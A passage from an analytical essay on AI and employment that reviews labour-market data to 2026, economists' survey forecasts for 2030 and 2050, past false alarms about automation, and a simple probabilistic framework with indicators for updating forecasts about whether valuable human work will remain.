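The figures are moderately encouraging on the first condition, that displaced workers have somewhere to go. Less exposed occupations have grown, and graduates have not had an unusual rise in unemployment. People are finding jobs more slowly, which suggests that moving to new work takes longer than it did. Almost none of the American studies measure the quality of the jobs people end up in, although the transition after 1980 hurt many workers without degrees by leaving them in worse jobs.

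Employment has held up where AI helps people and where the work depends on experience, so people still do some tasks better than machines. None of these studies isolates buyers who chose a person when a machine could have done the work equally well, so they provide no evidence about how much employment a preference for human work would support.

The slow spread of AI still seems to be protecting people who already have jobs. Together, the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI employed more people in June 2026 than in late 2022, so they are far from shrinking faster than workers leave them. The protection is weaker for new entrants, and Borri and colleagues' results suggest it may have weakened further since AI agents improved in late 2025.

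All of these data come from a period in which AI has been only a partial substitute for workers. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise for years before they collapse. An economist studying employment and pay a few years before such a collapse would find small average effects, as economists do now. Today's data are good evidence of what AI has done to workers up to 2026, but they are little help in telling whether people will keep essential work or are about to lose it.

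## Forecasts, and what the historical record lets a forecaster infer

For the next few decades, most economists forecast changes that have precedents in the last century, even when they are asked in a survey to assume very capable AI.

### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed forecasts are in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it.

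Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first all things considered and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. The table shows median forecasts.

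| Measure | Recent level | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | Economists, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | AI experts, 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of national output, per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults with a job or looking for one | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
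| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

With rapid progress, the share of adults who have a job would fall from about 60% to about 52%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation, or about 10 million people, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. Unemployment would barely rise, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Labour's share of income would fall by about ten percentage points, as much as Robert Allen estimates it fell in Britain in the first half of the nineteenth century.

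The household-income forecast is hard to reconcile with the others. At the growth rates the economists forecast for the rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 would be about 2.3 times its size in 2025. Workers' total pay would rise by almost 90% even with the smaller labour share, yet the economists forecast that the typical household's income would rise by only 24%. Population growth explains little of that gap. Either the economists expect most of the extra pay to go to people who already earn a lot, or they did not check that their answers were consistent.

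The medians also don't show how uncertain each economist is. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the economists' 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 after rapid AI progress as 45.5% to 61%. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

Shorter polls show the same uncertainty. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May poll of leading American economists on whether AI will substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years. With responses weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. But more than half expected AI to reduce the earnings potential of many highly skilled workers.

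In July, Indeed Hiring Lab asked a panel of 120 economists and labour-market experts about the next twelve months. Of those who answered the AI questions, 52% expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment and 35% expected a net gain. On wages, 57% expected AI to push down graduates' pay, and 34% expected the same for workers without degrees. The panel put software development near the top of both its list of occupations that would lose the most jobs to AI and its list of those that would gain the most.

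Some people in the technology industry expect far more disruption. In spring 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect from AI on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. That headline overstates the conflict, because McCrory described the present and Amodei's five years run until 2030.

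Companies' spending also reveals what they expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter note that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow roughly in line with their investment. They calculate that the planned spending makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The firms could be wrong, since railway investors in the 1840s also spent heavily and many of them lost their money.

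### How far the survey depends on the historical record

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave mostly historical reasons for expecting modest growth. They pointed to past growth rates and to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, shortages of chips and energy, and political instability. Conversable Economist (2026) similarly concludes from Charles Jones's figures that the inventions of the past 150 years may have been necessary just to keep American growth at 2%.

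The forecasts therefore do not independently confirm the historical record. If someone concludes from the past that AI will probably turn out well, and then becomes more confident because economists agree, they have counted the same evidence twice. The survey may have increased respondents' reliance on the record, since its website prominently displayed historical data beside each question. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on these data too heavily.

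The forecasts of AI progress are also going out of date quickly. The best AI system completed about 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index when the survey closed, and 16% by the summer. In February 2026, a separate expert panel already gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and broke down the variation in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2030. About 88% came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what a given amount of AI progress would do to the economy contributed 11.6%, and disagreement about how likely that progress was contributed only 0.2%. This contradicts economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute is about AI and hardly at all about economics.

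For 2050 the figures are 39.7% and 0.2%, but that comparison is less meaningful because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who assume the same AI in 2030 may still expect very different AI in 2050, and the calculation counts that difference as disagreement about economics.

### Korinek, Autor, Gimbel and Furman

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal published a discussion between Anton Korinek, David Autor and Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab. Autor said that technology automates work but also creates new expertise and new kinds of work. He didn't expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value" (quoted in MIT News, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*). Few pessimists need to deny this, because a horse's work still had economic value when the farmer sold the animal. The question for workers is whether their skills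 will be valuable enough to pay for a decent life.

Korinek thinks AI could end the scarcity of labour that has kept wages rising, a possibility he and Autor discussed online early in the year (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). He doesn't claim to know when or whether this will happen. He helped to organise the July statement warning of a change larger than the Industrial Revolution, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, quotes him saying that it is extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what comes next. More than 200 economists signed the statement, including 16 Nobel laureates. One signatory, Daron Acemoglu, expects AI to add little to productivity over ten years, so a signature shouldn't count as a forecast of upheaval.

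Gimbel is more concerned with the next few years. In the Oman Observer's article, she says the pressing question about a technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?" That question would still matter if Autor proved right about the long run, as it did for the English weavers, who were ruined even though their grandchildren found work.

Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, when it had about 35 staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people using AI could now do most of that staff's work. Furman had also worked there as a junior in the 1990s, writing memos, tracking data and drafting speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job today. It couldn't do the chair's job, which consists mainly of meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

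Furman stresses that the difference lies in the tasks, since some senior economists also spend their days on analysis. Juniors at the National Economic Council, another White House body, are probably safer than senior staff at his old office, because they run meetings and build coalitions. This is one expert's judgement about one small office, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. It still shows that valuable human work can survive in an organisation that needs 70% fewer people. Future chairs would also have fewer chances to learn the trade as Furman did.

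### The record of failed predictions

The best argument for trusting history is that many people have wrongly expected machines to cause lasting unemployment. David Ricardo warned in 1821 that machinery could harm workers. According to Chicago Booth Review, a BBC science programme said in 1978 that the microprocessor would eliminate millions of jobs. In 1982 Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which machines had replaced. Jeremy Rifkin predicted in *The End of Work* (1995) that information technology would eliminate tens of millions of jobs and raise unemployment worldwide, but by 2000 American unemployment had fallen to about 4%.

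Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth reviewed this history in 2015 and concluded that fears about the long run had been wrong, although workers often suffered during the adjustment. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) likewise concludes in *Should We Fear an AI-Induced Jobs Apocalypse* that technology has repeatedly disrupted labour markets without causing permanent mass unemployment.

Several predictions often listed as failures are less clearly wrong than that suggests. Keynes called technological unemployment a temporary phase and was wrong mainly about working hours. Ricardo said nobody would need labour if machines could do *all* the work, so two centuries of machines that do only part of it can't show that he was mistaken.

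### What the record can and cannot separate

Suppose a forecaster is considering three hypotheses and, before looking at any history, finds them equally likely:

- **Ruin:** large-scale automation causes lasting mass unemployment.
- **Always:** displaced workers, or their successors, always find other work, whatever machines can do.
- **While work remains:** they find other work only as long as machines leave people enough valuable work to do.

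The forecaster then looks at British industrialisation, the mid-century boom and the spread of computers, none of which caused lasting mass unemployment. Suppose each of these outcomes had a 10% chance under Ruin and a 95% chance under Always. The chance was also 95% under While work remains, because every machine in those periods was a partial substitute that left people plenty to do. To update, the forecaster multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

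| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of all three outcomes | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin | 33% | 0.1³ = 0.001 | 0.06% |
| Always | 33% | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 50% |
| While work remains | 33% | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 50% |

The record nearly eliminates Ruin, and people who predict that any powerful new machine will create mass unemployment deserve the scepticism they get. But it can't distinguish Always from While work remains, because both predict the same thing whenever machines are partial substitutes. Ten more transitions of that kind wouldn't help. A forecaster who began by thinking Always twice as likely as While work remains would still think so after studying the whole record.

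Only a case of general substitution could distinguish the hypotheses. The horse is the nearest example, but it is weak evidence because horses couldn't learn new trades. The choice between the hypotheses therefore depends mostly on economic reasoning. For the Always hypothesis to hold, some mechanism would have to keep people in decently paid work even if machines could do everything as well and more cheaply. Comparative advantage and Restrepo's floor under average wages both leave room for a large fall in pay.

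### A conditional forecast

A forecaster who can't choose between the two surviving hypotheses can still make a forecast, by estimating separately whether the valuable work will last:

P = p × a + (1 − p) × b

P is the chance that people will still be finding work at the end of the period. The forecaster might measure this by the share of adults aged 25 to 54 with jobs, because ageing affects that share less than it affects overall participation. The chance that enough valuable work remains for most people is p. The chance of a good outcome is a if that work remains and b if it doesn't.

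With a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, a forecaster who sets p at 0.9 gets P = 0.855 + 0.03, or about 0.89. A forecaster who sets p at 0.4 gets P = 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56. Someone who extrapolates the record and answers 95% has set p to 1, usually without noticing.

#### Choosing a

History is most useful for choosing *a*, because it consists of cases in which valuable work remained. But it contains few large cases. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed results. Employment held up in all three large transitions, so the rule gives 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Raising the estimate to 0.95 means also relying on smaller episodes, such as young women becoming secretaries and waitresses after the dial telephone replaced operators, and on economists' understanding of why new jobs appeared.

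The forecast depends more on how a good outcome is measured than on the arithmetic. Only the mid-century boom was clearly good for workers on every measure within their own careers, and one success in three gives a = 0.4. If b is 0.1 on that stricter standard, the chance of a good outcome is only 0.37 even at p = 0.9. A forecaster can therefore be confident that people will have jobs but doubtful that today's workers will do well.

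Faster diffusion should also lower a, because retirement would absorb less of the loss.

#### Choosing b

Even if machines can do nearly everything as well as people and more cheaply, employment might hold up because firms are slow to adopt them, lawmakers reserve jobs for people, or governments employ people directly. Karger and colleagues' economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation most, but fewer than 14% of them supported it. A forecaster who thinks voters would demand one anyway should choose a higher b. The value of b should be lower for wages than for employment, since people can keep jobs that pay very little.

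#### Choosing p

The economists give rapid AI progress a 14% chance, which suggests that p is at least 0.86 up to 2030, since even rapid progress would leave some work to people. Their forecasts rely heavily on that remaining work. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects care and service occupations to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while the share in office work stays flat and the share in skilled trades and industry falls. For that to happen, buyers would have to keep wanting people to do care and service work, or robots would have to remain bad at it.

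The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists three premises behind the alarmed view: AI will be able to do most white-collar tasks within about a decade, employers will adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs will appear. If a forecaster gives each premise a 60% chance and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 22%. But they are not independent, because AI that can do most office tasks is also easier to adopt and better able to take the new jobs, so the chance could be as high as 60%.

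#### Why the horizon matters

Suppose the chance that valuable work runs out is 3% in each year that it hasn't already done so. This is roughly what AI researchers' views imply: Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 2,778 of them whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. With a and b still at 0.95 and 0.3:

| Years ahead | p | P |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
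| 10 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

AI could leave people too little valuable work before it beats them at every task, which is a stricter test, or it could do so later, because some buyers would still prefer a person. The researchers also gave their estimates before most of the recent progress. But the same person can reasonably tell a 55-year-old accountant not to worry much and a 20-year-old that the odds are little better than even.

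#### The reply that every generation thought its case was special

People who expected earlier machines to end work also had reasons for thinking their own time was different, which should make a forecaster cautious. By Laplace's rule, four false alarms (Ricardo, the BBC programme, Leontief and Rifkin) give the next alarm a 1 in 6 chance of being right. Twenty more forgotten false alarms would lower that to about 1 in 26. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI might therefore start with a p between 0.83 and 0.96.

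A forecaster should then adjust that starting point using evidence about AI itself. The computers of 1978 could run a warehouse or read text aloud, but each new use needed its own program. No single machine then could be tested on architecture, animation and data analysis, or quadruple its pass rate on such tests within months. Transformer reports that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described the usual pattern of lost jobs and new ones and added, "This may be different." Wladawsky-Berger reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust such fears, but a much weaker reason to ignore measurements of what AI can do.

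### Indicators that should change a forecast

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, sort public data into three groups. Improvements in capability and falling costs come first, then investment and wide adoption, then effects on productivity and jobs. A forecaster who waits for unemployment to rise before revising a forecast will therefore revise it late.

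#### Slow diffusion

Karger and colleagues' survey provides some useful thresholds because it records what the median economist expects for 2030 if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid.

| Indicator | Recent reading | 2030, slow AI progress | 2030, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours in which generative AI helps | 3.35% | 8% | 24% |
| Annual growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
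| Labour share | 55.5% | 55% | 52% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% |

Unemployment is the least useful indicator, because an ordinary recession could raise it by a point. Assisted hours differ threefold between the scenarios. If a reading above 20% by 2030 is five times as likely after rapid progress as otherwise, it would raise the probability of rapid progress from 14% to about 45%. A low reading is less informative, since surveys of hours miss much of what AI agents do. Growth in output per hour above 3% for several years would be harder to dismiss, and it should lower a. A large lifelong occupation shrinking much faster than its workers retire should also lower a.

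#### Human-specific work

The most direct measure for on-screen work is the share of real freelance projects that AI completes to a client's standard. If that share rose from 16% to over half within two years, a forecaster should lower p for people who deliver their work as files. If it stalled for two years while developers kept spending more on AI, the forecaster should raise p.

Physical work and care matter more over 25 years, because the economists expect workers displaced from other jobs to move into them. The main sign to look for is a robot that can do a home carer's or electrician's tasks in unfamiliar buildings for less than the person's wage. If employment in care grows while pay falls, displaced workers are crowding into it, as spinners crowded into weaving. If clients still pay extra for a human carer once a good machine is available, p should rise.

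#### Somewhere to go

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll records, growth in less exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of young workers' losses in exposed ones. A forecaster should lower *a* if that fraction drops below a third while the rest of the economy is growing. A forecaster can use job-finding rates in a similar way, and should raise *a* if a recovery in hiring reaches exposed workers.

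Forecasters should choose their measure of exposure to AI before they see the results. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five common measures, and Lichtenberg reports that the measures disagreed most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Measures of what AI could do in theory gave consistently higher scores than records of what workers use it for. A telemarketer's job could therefore count as evidence of displacement under one measure and as a safe job for comparison under another.
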